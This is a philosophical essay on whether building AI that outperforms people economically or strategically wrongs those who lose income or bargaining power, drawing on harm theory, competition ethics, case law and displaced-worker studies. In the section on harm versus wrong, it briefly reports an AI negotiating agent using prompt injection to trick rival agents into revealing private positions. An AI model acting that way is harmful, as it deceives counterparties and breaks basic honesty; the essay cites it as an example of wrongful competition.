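# Is it permissible to develop AI that outperforms people economically or strategically?

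## How outperforming people could wrong them

AI systems now do paid work that people used to do, and they bargain, persuade and plan for the companies and individuals who use them. Some people lose income, work or influence as a result. The ethical question is whether developers wrong these people by building AI that outperforms them, and what developers owe them if they go ahead.

The first is a freelance translator. In 2017 a good Chinese agency could charge 350 to 500 yuan for a thousand characters of high-end written translation. By 2026 the common rate was 150 to 200 yuan or less, and agencies were turning much of the remaining work into lower-paid correction of machine drafts, according to *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an account of four translators from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Suppose a translator who lived on such work loses her clients, one after another, to an AI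 system that gives them a passable text immediately and for almost nothing. She is as good at her job as she ever was. This is economic outperformance, in which AI does paid work better or more cheaply than people and so takes their sales, jobs or wages.

The second case is a small supplier that bills a large manufacturer $40,000. Until recently the manufacturer might well have paid without haggling. Vladimir Keil runs Lio, a company that sells AI purchasing agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own). He says that big firms never negotiated purchases under $50,000 because they lacked the staff, and that Lio's agent now does it automatically (鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*). By this reasoning, even a mediocre agent is worth having, since the alternative was no negotiation. Keil has a product to sell, but Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators with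 their suppliers at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The supplier's owner, who answers the agent's messages between other jobs, stays in business but gives up a few per cent of the price. This is strategic outperformance, in which AI is better than people at getting its way, or its user's way, against others in bargaining, persuasion, politics or conflict.

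In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an experiment of this kind with real goods. It had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, and in two of the four runs it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as the others did. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that more capable agents struck better bargains in simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses, and that the seller's choice of model affected the price much more than the buyer's. In both experiments agents bargained with other agents, so the results apply more directly to a supplier with a cheap agent than to an owner who haggles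 unaided.

How far AI outperforms people in late 2026 depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month. On multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the top model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5%. Models do worse on whole freelance projects. For the Remote Labor Index, human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept a model's work on 240 real projects. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. The two best met 65% of the standard for human employees, so a person still had to check and repair the output. Epoch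 had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

### Three accounts of harm

The translator has plainly lost something, but philosophers disagree about when a loss is a harm. Much of what follows depends on which account of harm one accepts.

Counterfactual accounts of harm compare what happens to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, calls these accounts the dominant ones. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives an exact version: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of it. The "closest possible world" is the way things would have gone without the event, with everything else as similar as possible.

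So the translator must compare her present income with what she would be earning now had AI translation never improved, not with what she earned in 2017. In 虎嗅网's account, the pandemic halved one interpreting firm's income before the current systems arrived, and foreign companies then cut back their business in China. Those losses would have happened anyway. But AI translation seems to have caused further losses, since *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment in the United States declined in areas that took up Google Translate more. On the counterfactual account, then, AI translation has probably harmed the translator.

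It is less clear that any particular company harmed the translator. If one developer had held its model back, a rival might have taken the same clients a few months later, leaving her hardly better off. Every developer could say this, so it might seem that nobody harmed her. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. Omissions raise a second difficulty. A man who keeps an old car that he might have given to his neighbour leaves the neighbour worse off than otherwise, yet few people would call that harm. The translator's clients could likewise say that they merely stopped giving her work. A developer would find that harder to say, since it built a model and put it on the market.

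Rabenberg, in *Harm*, counts the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg among the influential defenders of the counterfactual view, but for legal purposes Feinberg used a narrower notion, on which a setback to someone's interests is a harm only if it also violates that person's rights. Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, show why one might want this condition. Suppose Taylor Swift retires for good and leaves millions of fans miserable. If every severe loss of welfare were a harm, and harm always gave the state some reason to use force, the state would have some reason to make her keep singing. Feinberg's account avoids this conclusion because the fans have no right to her songs.

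Kogelmann and Carroll consider which rights might be violated when a cheap pear company drives Ann, an apple seller, out of business, and their answers also apply to a translator competing with an AI system. If people had a right to face no competition, the translator would violate it herself by competing with other translators. If she had a right to a successful business, the state would have to force clients to hire her, or pay her when they did not. A right to employment is more plausible, but it covers reasonably satisfying work of some kind, not her preferred trade, and it binds the state, not her competitors. On Feinberg's account, the translator has therefore suffered no harm unless some other right of hers was violated. One candidate, which Ann lacks, is a claim over her past translations if the developer trained its system on them.

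Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, tied harm to autonomy. He held that we harm people when we diminish their prospects by leaving them without an adequate range of options, weakening their capacity to choose, or making them objectionably dependent on others. As Kogelmann and Carroll read Raz, options are adequate when they include choices of real consequence, differ from one another, and let people develop their abilities. Whether AI harms a translator by outperforming her therefore depends on what else she can do. 虎嗅网 describes four translators. One narrowed her firm to medical work and earns steadily. Another checks compliance for a drug maker and translates on the side for good money. A third has kept translation only as a sideline, and a fourth, who had a gift for interpreting, moved into a different line of work and regrets the lost dream. None of them, even the fourth, seems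 to lack adequate options in Raz's sense. Newcomers have it worse, since clients now want experience and the cheap jobs that used to provide it are disappearing, but a young linguist can still train for something else.

Much depends on that "something else". Kogelmann and Carroll reach the same verdict about Ann only for normal labour markets. They allow that in a depression, if picking up litter were the only job open to her, she would have suffered a harm on Raz's account. A technology that closed many trades at once could put the translator in that position. The supplier's loss is easier to classify, because she is worse off than she would have been but her range of options is about the same.

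### From harm to wrong

Much of the dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish harming someone from wronging them. Harming someone means setting back their interests, while wronging them means breaching a duty owed to that particular person, who can then complain on their own behalf. Either can happen without the other. The better candidate for a job harms the runner-up by getting it but wrongs nobody. A stranger who sleeps in an empty house without permission wrongs the owner, even if he leaves it spotless and does no damage.

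In the strategic case, whether a person is wronged depends on how the agent wins. If the manufacturer's agent argues well, the supplier is poorer but may have no complaint. But MIT researchers ran a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and PYMNTS reports that one strong performer used prompt injection, slipping opposing agents text that they treated as an instruction, to trick them into revealing their private negotiating positions. A supplier who lost a sale that way could complain about being tricked, however much or little money she lost. She might not notice, just as the employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's market did not notice that they were getting worse deals, but she could still have a complaint.

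An act can also be impermissible without wronging anyone in particular, for instance because it does far more harm than good. So whether the translator has a complaint doesn't settle whether the developer acted permissibly.

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed, whereas a final verdict takes all the reasons into account. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson holds that losses that people suffer through price changes give buyers a pro tanto reason to shop differently, for example when more expensive wheat would hurt the poor. Kogelmann and Carroll grant this for the sake of argument but contend that the reason rarely settles what a buyer should do. Even when a reason is outweighed, the person who acts against it may still owe something to those affected. Someone who breaks a promise to drive a neighbour to hospital acts rightly but still owes the promisee an explanation,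 and perhaps the cost of a wasted ticket. Similarly, a developer might be justified in going ahead and still owe the translator something.

Any complaint must also be against someone, and at least four parties contribute to the translator's loss. The developer builds the system. The deployer uses it, as the agency does when it replaces her drafts with a machine's and offers her the work of correcting them. The customer prefers the cheaper text. The state sets the rules of the market and decides what help people get if they lose their living. In the supplier's case the manufacturer is the deployer, and there may be two developers, one that trained the underlying model and one, like Lio, that made a purchasing agent out of it. The developer usually doesn't compete directly with the translator. In Ann's market it would be the nursery that sold the pear trees, which is only indirectly involved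 in the ruin of the stall, though its role would be harder to overlook if it supplied every fruit seller in the country.

### The argument, step by step

The case against building AI that outperforms people can now be put as an argument with five premises.

1. AI that outperforms people leaves some of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Developers help to bring this about.
3. Helping to bring about such losses needs a justification.
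4. The competition defence, the claim that people who lose to fair competition have not been wronged and are owed nothing by the winner, does not supply one.
5. Nothing else supplies one.

If all five hold without qualification, building such AI is impermissible. If some justification works only under a condition, building it would be permissible only for a developer who meets the duties that condition creates. For example, large benefits to the public might justify the losses only if the people who lose out get a share.

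Premise 1 is only about some people, so few would reject it outright, but optimists about work doubt that the losses are large or lasting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in that result. The result is also compatible with premise 1, because new projects restore the translator's income only if she gets them.

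Some reject premise 2 because they place responsibility on parties more directly involved in the loss than the developer. Kogelmann and Carroll ask why the pear company in particular should be blamed for Ann's ruin, when employers could have offered her a job, neighbours could have kept buying apples, and the state had a duty to secure her options. A developer is less directly involved than the pear company was. But the premise claims only that developers contribute to the loss, and several parties can contribute to the same loss. Rejecting the premise therefore requires an argument that making the loss possible counts for nothing.

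Kogelmann and Carroll mainly dispute premise 3. Swift does not have to justify her retirement to her fans, however much they suffer, and on their view the pear company owes Ann no justification either, since it violates none of her rights. Much of their argument depends on this step, because they agree with Richard Endörfer, the philosopher they are criticising, that if losses through prices were harms, there would be no principled way to exempt them from the rule that the state has reason to prevent harm. A defender of premise 3 can answer that Swift merely stops giving, whereas a developer starts something new, but this does not distinguish the developer from the pear company. The defender should probably accept that the pear company needs a justification too, and add that it normally has one. The translator's case then depends most on premise 4.

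People who think that fair competition settles the matter, including most economists, will reject premise 4. Some opponents of premise 5 point to the benefits of AI. More than a billion people use Google Translate every month, in nearly 250 languages, and many of them could never have paid a translator. Others argue that a developer who holds back does not spare the translator any harm, because another company will sell her clients much the same system.

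## Why outcompeting someone is usually permitted

People who reject premise 4 can appeal to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's losses, wasted effort and disappointment. He still thought it "better for the general interest of mankind" that people pursue their aims without being deterred by such consequences. Society therefore, he argued, gives disappointed competitors no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

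English judges had reached a similar result four and a half centuries earlier. In the Gloucester Grammar School case of 1410, two schoolmasters sued a competitor whose school had forced down the fees they could charge, and lost. An index of medieval cases at Boston University School of Law records Judge Hankford's comment that a person can have *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal injury. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mogul Steamship v. McGregor* (1892). A group of shipping companies had cut their rates on the China tea trade to keep a rival out, and gave rebates to merchants who shipped only with them. The Lords found nothing unlawful in this, since the companies wanted the trade for themselves and had used neither fraud nor violence.

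The Minnesota Supreme Court set a limit on the freedom to compete in *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909). Tuttle, a village barber, alleged that a rich banker had set up a rival barber's shop solely to ruin him, not to make money. The court held that a barber could sue over this, although he could not have sued an ordinary rival who took just as many of his customers. So whether taking someone's customers is a legal wrong can depend on the rival's purpose.

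### Market harm and pollution

The law is much less tolerant of most other serious losses that one person causes another. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, compares two cases. In the first, a drug company called PollMed keeps its costs down by dumping toxic waste in a river it doesn't own, and villagers downstream who drink the water suffer liver damage. In the second, a pear company called CheapPears drives Ann's apple stall, her only source of income, out of business. Most people think the state should stop PollMed, but far fewer think it should stop CheapPears, although Ann's loss could be as serious as a villager's.

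Economists call both effects externalities, because in each case one person's welfare depends on something that another person controls. Ann's welfare depends on how many pears CheapPears sells, and the villagers' welfare depends on how much waste PollMed dumps. The waste reaches the villagers through the river, whereas CheapPears affects Ann only through what her customers will pay for apples. Endörfer reserves the term "market harm" for severe losses that come through prices, so a slightly higher grocery bill doesn't count.

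Economists care about this difference because it affects efficiency. An allocation of goods is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. PollMed pays for its raw materials and wages but uses the river for free, so it makes more drugs, and sells them more cheaply, than it would if it had to pay for the damage. Arthur Pigou proposed to correct this by making the polluter bear the full cost, for example through a tax. A tax on CheapPears to protect Ann would instead make the outcome less efficient, because it would push the price of pears above the cost of supplying them, and some people would go without pears that they would gladly have bought at cost.

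### What the efficiency argument proves

Suppose established sellers make a product for $8 a unit and sell 100 units at $10. An entrant finds a way to make it for $6 and sells it at cost. Sales rise to 140 units, and the established sellers, who can't match the price, close down.

The sellers used to earn $2 on each of 100 units, so they lose $200. Buyers save $4 on each of those 100 units, or $400. They also gain from the 40 extra units, though by less per unit, because the people who now buy them would not have paid $10. If those people value the product at amounts spread evenly between $6 and $10, they gain an average of $2 a unit, or $80 in total. Buyers therefore gain $480, and the net gain is $280. Of this, $200 comes from making the first 100 units more cheaply and $80 from the new sales. The other $200 that buyers gain is the sellers' old profit.

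The buyers could pay the sellers their $200 and still be $280 better off, but they don't. Endörfer grants that in a perfectly competitive market buyers gain at least as much from a fall in price as sellers lose, but he points out that the change is not a Pareto improvement, since some people end up worse off. Telling a seller that others gained more than she lost does not explain why she should bear the cost of their cheap goods.

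The figures would also be the same if the entrant had cut its costs to $6 by stealing the plans for a better machine from one of the established sellers. Buyers would still gain $480 and sellers would still lose $200, but the seller whose plans were stolen would clearly have a complaint. So a net gain is not enough to show that nobody has a complaint.

Even the net gain depends on assumptions. The calculation is in dollars, and a dollar matters more to some people than to others. If a hundred comfortable households save $4 each while one seller loses the $200 she lives on, her loss of welfare may well be greater than their gain. The calculation also counts all of the old sellers' production costs as savings, including wages. Suppose wages made up $400 of the $800 in costs, the workers find no other job, and their free time is worth nothing to them. Their lost $400 then turns a net gain of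 $280 into a net loss of $120. The efficiency argument therefore works best when displaced workers soon find comparable jobs.

### Four grounds for an exception

Endörfer's version of the harm principle gives the state a pro tanto reason to interfere with any conduct that harms other people. Anyone who accepts this principle but thinks the state should leave CheapPears alone must explain why market harms are different. Endörfer considers explanations based on efficiency, property rights, consent and the welfare state, and rejects them all.

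On the efficiency view, the state should not interfere with voluntary transactions if doing so would upset an efficient allocation. Endörfer's objection uses the Coase theorem. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who owns what, people will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Suppose that a judge who is a cousin of PollMed's chief executive grants the company a right to pollute the river. Dumping is worth $500 to PollMed, and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers. They pay the company $501 to stop, so it ends up $1 better off than if it had kept dumping, and they end up $99 better off. Or suppose that Alice enjoys breaking legs and values the chance to break Bob's at $50. Bob values his unbroken legs at $60, so he pays her $51 not to break them. Both bargains are efficient. Endörfer concludes that people who let efficiency override harm must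 also oppose state interference in these cases, and so give up the harm principle.

Defenders of competition can fairly reply that Bob pays only because Alice threatens him, and that nobody meant to protect threats. Mill had excluded force from the start. But this reply relies on Bob's right to his legs, not on efficiency, so it matters who was entitled to what before the bargaining began.

That suggests property rights might do better. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a lace-maker with a cupboard full of lace to sell at the next day's market. That afternoon, someone invents a machine that makes lace only an expert can tell from hers. Her stock loses much of its value, but the inventor has not touched it, and Thomson thought he had clearly infringed none of her rights. One could say that she owns the lace but not its price. Similarly, CheapPears owns its pears and may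 sell them, whereas PollMed has no just claim to the river and Alice has none to Bob's legs.

Endörfer answers that this only raises the question of which property rights are just. If Ann starves after losing her stall, her starvation is a reason to doubt the rules of ownership and sale that allowed it. He cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who observed that market harms can drive people from their homes, occupations and countries, and asked how actions with such effects could raise no questions of justice. This objection is strong where people starve, but weaker where the lace-maker can earn her living another way. Even in the worst case, it seems to be a reason to limit the damage, not to think the inventor took something that belonged to her.

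A reviewer suggested another comparison to Endörfer, this time with marriage. If two people want to marry the same person, the one who is turned down may suffer badly, but a free choice of spouse is important enough to allow that, and perhaps a free choice of fruit is too. Endörfer replies that forcing someone into a marriage would severely limit their autonomy, while restricting what a fruit company may sell would not. He seems right about the company, but a rule that kept Ann's customers buying her apples would also restrict the customers, though in a much smaller matter than marriage.

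Wolff (2006), in *Libertarianism, Utility, and Economic Competition*, raises the problem for libertarians who believe in natural rights that nobody may violate, whatever the consequences. He imagines a business that employs scribes to copy texts by hand, and a richer rival that sets up a printing press. The competition may ruin the scribes' employer as thoroughly as if the rival had burned down the premises or an employee had stolen the year's takings. Wolff asks why capitalist legal systems give the employer rights against arson and theft but none against competition.

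Libertarians often say that people are free to trade as they like. But nobody's freedom includes violating other people's rights, so this answer assumes what libertarians need to prove, that competition violates no rights. Wolff thinks it is also not enough to say that the owner took a risk by going into business, since someone who moves to a high-crime area for the cheap housing also takes a risk and still has a right against theft. And although the customers could have left for any reason, or for none, they actually left because of the press, so the press still caused the loss.

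Almost anyone can defend competition by saying that everyone benefits from a system that includes it, except the libertarians Wolff has in mind, because they don't let good consequences decide what rights people have. He concludes that those who praise free competition most may be the worst placed to defend it. They could still try to build on Thomson's example by arguing that a right to the value of one's lace, as opposed to the lace itself, would be a right to control what other people choose to make and buy, which a libertarian has reason to reject. Wolff would question whether this argument does more than restate the view that competition violates no rights.

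The economist Friedrich Hayek appealed to something closer to consent. He wrote that once people have "agreed to play the game" and profited from it, they must accept the results even when the results go against them. Critics such as Hausman object that hardly anyone can live outside the market, so most people never agreed to anything. Ann's choice to sell apples and not lemons doesn't seem to show that she consented to the risks of the apple trade either, because she would have to buy lemons before she could sell any. Endörfer points out that the villagers could also escape PollMed's waste at some cost, by moving away. Nobody would take their staying as consent to the pollution.

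Perhaps, then, Ann consents if she can expect to gain from the market overall. Endörfer accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that consent would then depend on wealth. A rich apple seller can afford a bad year, but one without savings risks going hungry, and it may not be rational for her to agree to that risk. Unless some of the wealth is redistributed, the argument applies only to people who can afford to lose.

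A welfare state redistributes in this way. Endörfer argues that Ann's loss would still raise a question of justice even if she received generous unemployment benefit, because taxpayers would then be paying for a loss that CheapPears and its customers caused. When Alice breaks Bob's legs, the state doesn't just pay Bob's hospital bill and leave her alone. He thinks that CheapPears and its customers should likewise bear more of the cost than people who had nothing to do with Ann's ruin, though not necessarily all of it. One way to do this would be to tax people according to how much they contribute to serious market harms.

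The comparison with Alice is convincing only if CheapPears has done something wrong, which is the point in dispute. If the benefit is instead a cost of maintaining a useful practice, it seems reasonable for everyone who gains from the practice, including most taxpayers, to help pay for it. Endörfer would answer that this first requires showing why selling pears is such a practice and dumping waste to make cheap medicine is not. Still, the welfare-state argument has an important advantage over the others because it offers something to Ann herself.

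### Counting the harm and allowing it anyway

All four arguments try to exempt market harms from a principle that covers other harms. Saunders argues in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* that Mill never wanted an exemption. Mill's harm principle allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others, but it doesn't imply that every harm to others justifies coercion. Mill used the overcrowded profession to illustrate this point, and the example works only if the losers suffer harm of the relevant kind.

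Mill also called trade a social act, which society has the authority to regulate, and said the case for free trade rests on different grounds from the case for individual liberty. Saunders identifies the grounds for free trade as utilitarian. Competition generally keeps prices low, and Mill thought monopoly was worse than competition. But he was willing to let the law restrict even childbearing, because a larger supply of workers threatened to lower wages, and he held that society ought to insure all its members against extreme want. Jeremy Bentham, the older utilitarian, had been more protective still. Wolff reports that Bentham favoured introducing the printing press in Tripoli and Greece, but advised in 1822 that it should not put the existing scribes out of work unless they got other work that was at least as advantageous. Bentham worried about the scribes' distress and the hostility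 to new inventions it would cause.

On Saunders's reading, Ann's loss counts, but the benefits of competition normally outweigh it. This avoids the trouble with Alice and Bob, because a practice of breaking legs, or of taking money not to, has no comparable benefits. It also means that the competition defence depends on the facts, so if competition in some market did more harm than good, Mill would have had no objection in principle to restricting it.

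Wilkinson, in *Market harms and market benefits*, thinks that philosophers have dismissed market harms because they chose unrepresentative examples. One is Thomson's lace-maker. Another comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared people leading their own lives to swimmers in separate lanes, each free to concentrate on winning. In such cases the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same thing to the winner. Many real cases are different. In Bengal in 1943, hoarders, panic buyers and speculators made rice too expensive for the poorest people, who had not chosen to compete with them. About three million people died in the famine that followed, although the province had produced its largest rice crop to date.

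Ordinary shopping has similar effects on a smaller scale. Someone who buys more of a product adds to demand, which raises the price for other buyers and so moves money from them to the producers. Wilkinson estimates the amount as

A ≈ S / (e_s + |e_d|),

where S is what the shopper spends, and e_s and e_d are the elasticities of supply and demand, which measure how strongly the quantities respond to a change in price. For quinoa he puts these at 0.43 and at most 0.29 in size, so that $10 spent on quinoa moves at least $13.90 from other consumers to producers. For wheat, where estimates vary a great deal, $10 moves somewhere between $5 and $67. A single purchase will nearly always leave the price where it was, but has a tiny chance of tipping it by a large amount, and the formula gives the average effect. Since quinoa farmers tend to be poorer than the people who eat quinoa, while wheat tends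 to go from richer producers to poorer consumers, Wilkinson concludes that a shopper who likes both equally ought to buy the quinoa.

This doesn't directly condemn CheapPears, because Wilkinson writes about shoppers, not rival sellers. But he also considers a reply that any company might make, that people do their duty so long as they follow the rules of a just market. He argues that the speculators in Bengal would then have done nothing wrong unless the market there was unjust. Either a free market in staple foods is not always just, or following its rules is not always enough to do one's duty.

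Kogelmann and Carroll dispute both Endörfer's conclusion and Wilkinson's. Against Endörfer, they argue that CheapPears violates none of Ann's rights. Moral rights have to hold for everyone, so if there were a right to face no competition, Ann would violate it herself by competing with others. A right to employment would bind the state rather than CheapPears, and the state could honour it through public works, as the economist Pavlina Tcherneva proposes. They add that Ann normally has other options. She could sell fruit for CheapPears, find a job in marketing, or go back to school for a career in medicine or data analysis.

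The argument about universal rights is hard to answer, but it rules out only a right against competition as such. Everyone could consistently have a right against competitors who cheat, or a right to help when competition leaves them destitute. The claim about options is less secure, because even in a normal labour market, a stallholder who has just lost her only income may struggle to pay for medical school.

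Kogelmann and Carroll reply to Wilkinson that market harms and benefits tend to fade. A high price attracts new suppliers, who bring it down. Quinoa rose from about $0.25 a pound in 2000 to about $4, then fell to $0.60 by the end of 2014, after farmers elsewhere began growing it. High prices also encourage people to look for substitutes. When timber became scarce and expensive in sixteenth-century England, ironworkers and engineers had good reason to learn how to use coal. Someone who bought extra timber to help poor growers might therefore have sped up the switch to coal and ruined them sooner.

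This is a good reply to people who hope to help producers by buying more from them, but a weaker one to producers who lose their market to something better. New supply can cancel a price rise within a few years, but nothing similar brings the timber growers' customers back once coal is both cheaper and better. In Kogelmann and Carroll's own example, everyone switches to coal and the timber market collapses.

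### When a competitor does have a complaint

Thomson asks whether the winner has violated one of the loser's rights, and so do Kogelmann and Carroll. Cornell (2020) argues in *Competition Wrongs* that a competitor can have a complaint even if none of its rights were violated. POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that had "pomegranate blueberry" in large letters on its label. The drink was 99.4% apple and grape juice, with 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry. The label misled shoppers but did not mention POM, and POM had no right to keep its customers. Still, POM lost business because of the label and could resent it in a way that an uninvolved company could not.

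Cornell explains this by asking why anybody may harm a competitor in the first place. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a boxer may think only about winning, because a match in which the fighters helped each other would be pointless, and the rules, gloves and ringside doctor limit the damage. The purpose of markets is to benefit society, and they do this better if sellers don't hold back for fear of hurting one another. Competitors therefore have a licence to harm their rivals without having to answer for it, but only while their conduct fits the purpose of the competition. A company that misleads consumers breaks a duty to the public and, on Cornell's view, thereby wrongs the rival that loses business as a result.

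*Tuttle v. Buck* fits this account, since a banker who opens a shop only to ruin a barber is not competing in the way that makes competition worth having. The account also covers companies that save money by mistreating people other than their customers. Diva Limousine, a car service in California, sued Uber, alleging that Uber had unlawfully classed its drivers as contractors and so undercut companies that obeyed the law. California's labour law exists to protect workers, but in 2019 a court let Diva, a competitor, go ahead with its case.

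Cornell thinks that a simpler principle, that competitors have a right that their rivals obey the rules, would cover both too little and too much. It would cover too little because it would exclude companies like Static Control, which sold parts to companies that refurbished used Lexmark printer cartridges but did not compete with Lexmark itself. The US Supreme Court let Static Control sue Lexmark for allegedly misleading customers about whether they had to return the cartridges. The right would cover too much because it would give a company a complaint even when a rival's misleading advertisement backfires and hurts only the rival.

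Cornell points to two features of the law that suggest POM is suing over its own grievance, and not merely because competitors have the money and the motive to enforce rules that exist for everybody else. The damages depend on what the competitor lost, not on what consumers lost, and Coca-Cola could defend itself by arguing that POM's own advertising was misleading. These features are only indirect evidence about morality, but the moral complaint seems plausible without them.

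Cornell's view makes some complaints hard to judge. Before launching the iPad, Apple offered the big publishers contracts that led them to confront Amazon together over its low e-book prices, and average prices rose by 23.9% within a year. An appeals court ruled against Apple two to one, but the dissenting judge thought Apple had opened up a market that Amazon dominated. If Cornell is right, whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on which of them was better for the market as a whole, and economists can disagree about that for years.

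### The conditions of the defence

The competition defence depends on certain conditions, and anyone extending it to AI must show that they still hold. Its defenders don't all rely on the same conditions. Thomson's argument, for example, depends mainly on what the winner does to the loser's property, and Mill's on the benefits to society.

1. The winner uses fair means. It doesn't win by force, fraud, theft or deception, whether the victims are its rivals, its customers or its workers.
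2. The winner has a just claim to what it sells and to what it used to make it.
3. The winner wants the trade for itself, and is not just out to ruin someone.
4. The winner pays its own costs and doesn't shift them to outsiders, as PollMed did.
5. The benefits to society are large enough to outweigh the losses, when one counts how much the money matters to each person and not only how much money there is.
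6. The losers took part in the same contest and could have won it, or at least stood to gain from a system of such contests.
7. The losers can find other work that is reasonably good.
8. If they can't, somebody, usually the state, keeps them from destitution.

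## What people lose when machines do their work better

How much displaced people lose, and whether they can find other reasonably good work, are largely questions of fact. Economists have answered them best for people who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Most of those layoffs happened decades before chatbots could have caused them.

### After a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used state records of quarterly earnings to follow workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. Each had been at one firm since at least 1974. About 9,600 left their firms between 1980 and 1986, and about 14,000 stayed. Some of those who left had presumably resigned or been fired for bad work, so the economists looked separately at people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30% from their late-1970s peak. Most of these people had probably lost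 their jobs for economic reasons.

The study then estimated what these people would have earned if they had kept their jobs, which is the comparison that the counterfactual account of harm calls for. Slightly simplified, the model is

y_it = α_i + γ_t + βx_it + δ_k + ε_it,

where y_it is the earnings of worker i in quarter t. The term α_i stands for whatever permanently sets that worker apart, γ_t for ups and downs that affect everyone, x_it for age and sex, and ε_it for what the model can't explain. The term of interest is δ_k, the effect of displacement k quarters after it happens, which is zero for people who stayed.

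Six years after losing their jobs in a mass layoff, people still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old earnings. The gap hardly narrowed after the third year. It had begun about three years before the layoff, partly because troubled firms were already temporarily laying people off. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the next job. Displaced manufacturing workers who found another job in manufacturing earned 18 to 20% less than expected six years later, while those who had to leave manufacturing earned 38% less. Workers displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, lost about $700 more a quarter than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if the labour market had been as strong across the state as it was in Philadelphia, the average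 long-term loss would have been only 30% smaller. So it seems too optimistic to assume that displaced workers in a healthy economy soon find equally good jobs.

Most of these people found work again, but at lower pay. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly wages dropped and were slow to recover. Moving to less generous employers explained just 17% of the losses.

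Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to federal records of deaths up to 2006. It studied men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979 and then lost their jobs as the firm shrank. In the years just after displacement, these men died at a rate 50 to 100% higher than similar men who kept their jobs. Twenty years later the rate was still 10 to 15% higher. If the increase continued, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Men close to retirement were hardly affected.

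Firms might have dismissed their least healthy employees, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting the employees who stayed as well as those who left, and found similar results. They calculate that lower average earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in deaths, assuming that income itself explains the link between income and mortality in their data.

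They also think their figures may be somewhat high for displaced workers in general, because the recession of the early 1980s was so severe in Pennsylvania. European studies have had mixed results. One found extra deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while another found no such effect in Finland. European workers often have universal health insurance and usually lose less income when they lose their jobs, so some of the damage in Pennsylvania may have come from the way the United States treats people who are out of work.

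The losses can spread beyond the people who are laid off. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 to 2007, some of which made the kinds of goods that China had begun to export in bulk. American demand might also have drawn in imports, so the study used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the growth that came from China. More exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force, and drew more in disability and other benefits. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period.

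Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, mostly blames machines instead. Nye, a philosopher, thinks people overlook displacement because they expect mass unemployment. In his view, automation has been pushing people into worse jobs for forty years. Across the OECD countries, the share of mid-skilled jobs fell by 9.5 percentage points, while low-skilled jobs gained 1.9 points and high-skilled jobs 7.6. He cites an estimate that automation and other productivity gains caused 88% of the fall in manufacturing jobs. Added to the quarter that Autor, Dorn and Hanson trace to China, that exceeds 100%. The two estimates cover different years, but they suggest how hard it is to divide job losses among their causes, even with decades of data.

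### Which of these losses carry over to AI

The Pennsylvania findings apply most directly to a long-serving employee whose company lays off much of its staff because AI can do the work. She might do worse than the average worker in the study. A steelworker who lost his job at one plant could still use his skills at another that was hiring. If AI lowers the price of a skill everywhere, the 38% loss among workers who left manufacturing may be a better guide, though they may also have differed in other ways from those who stayed.

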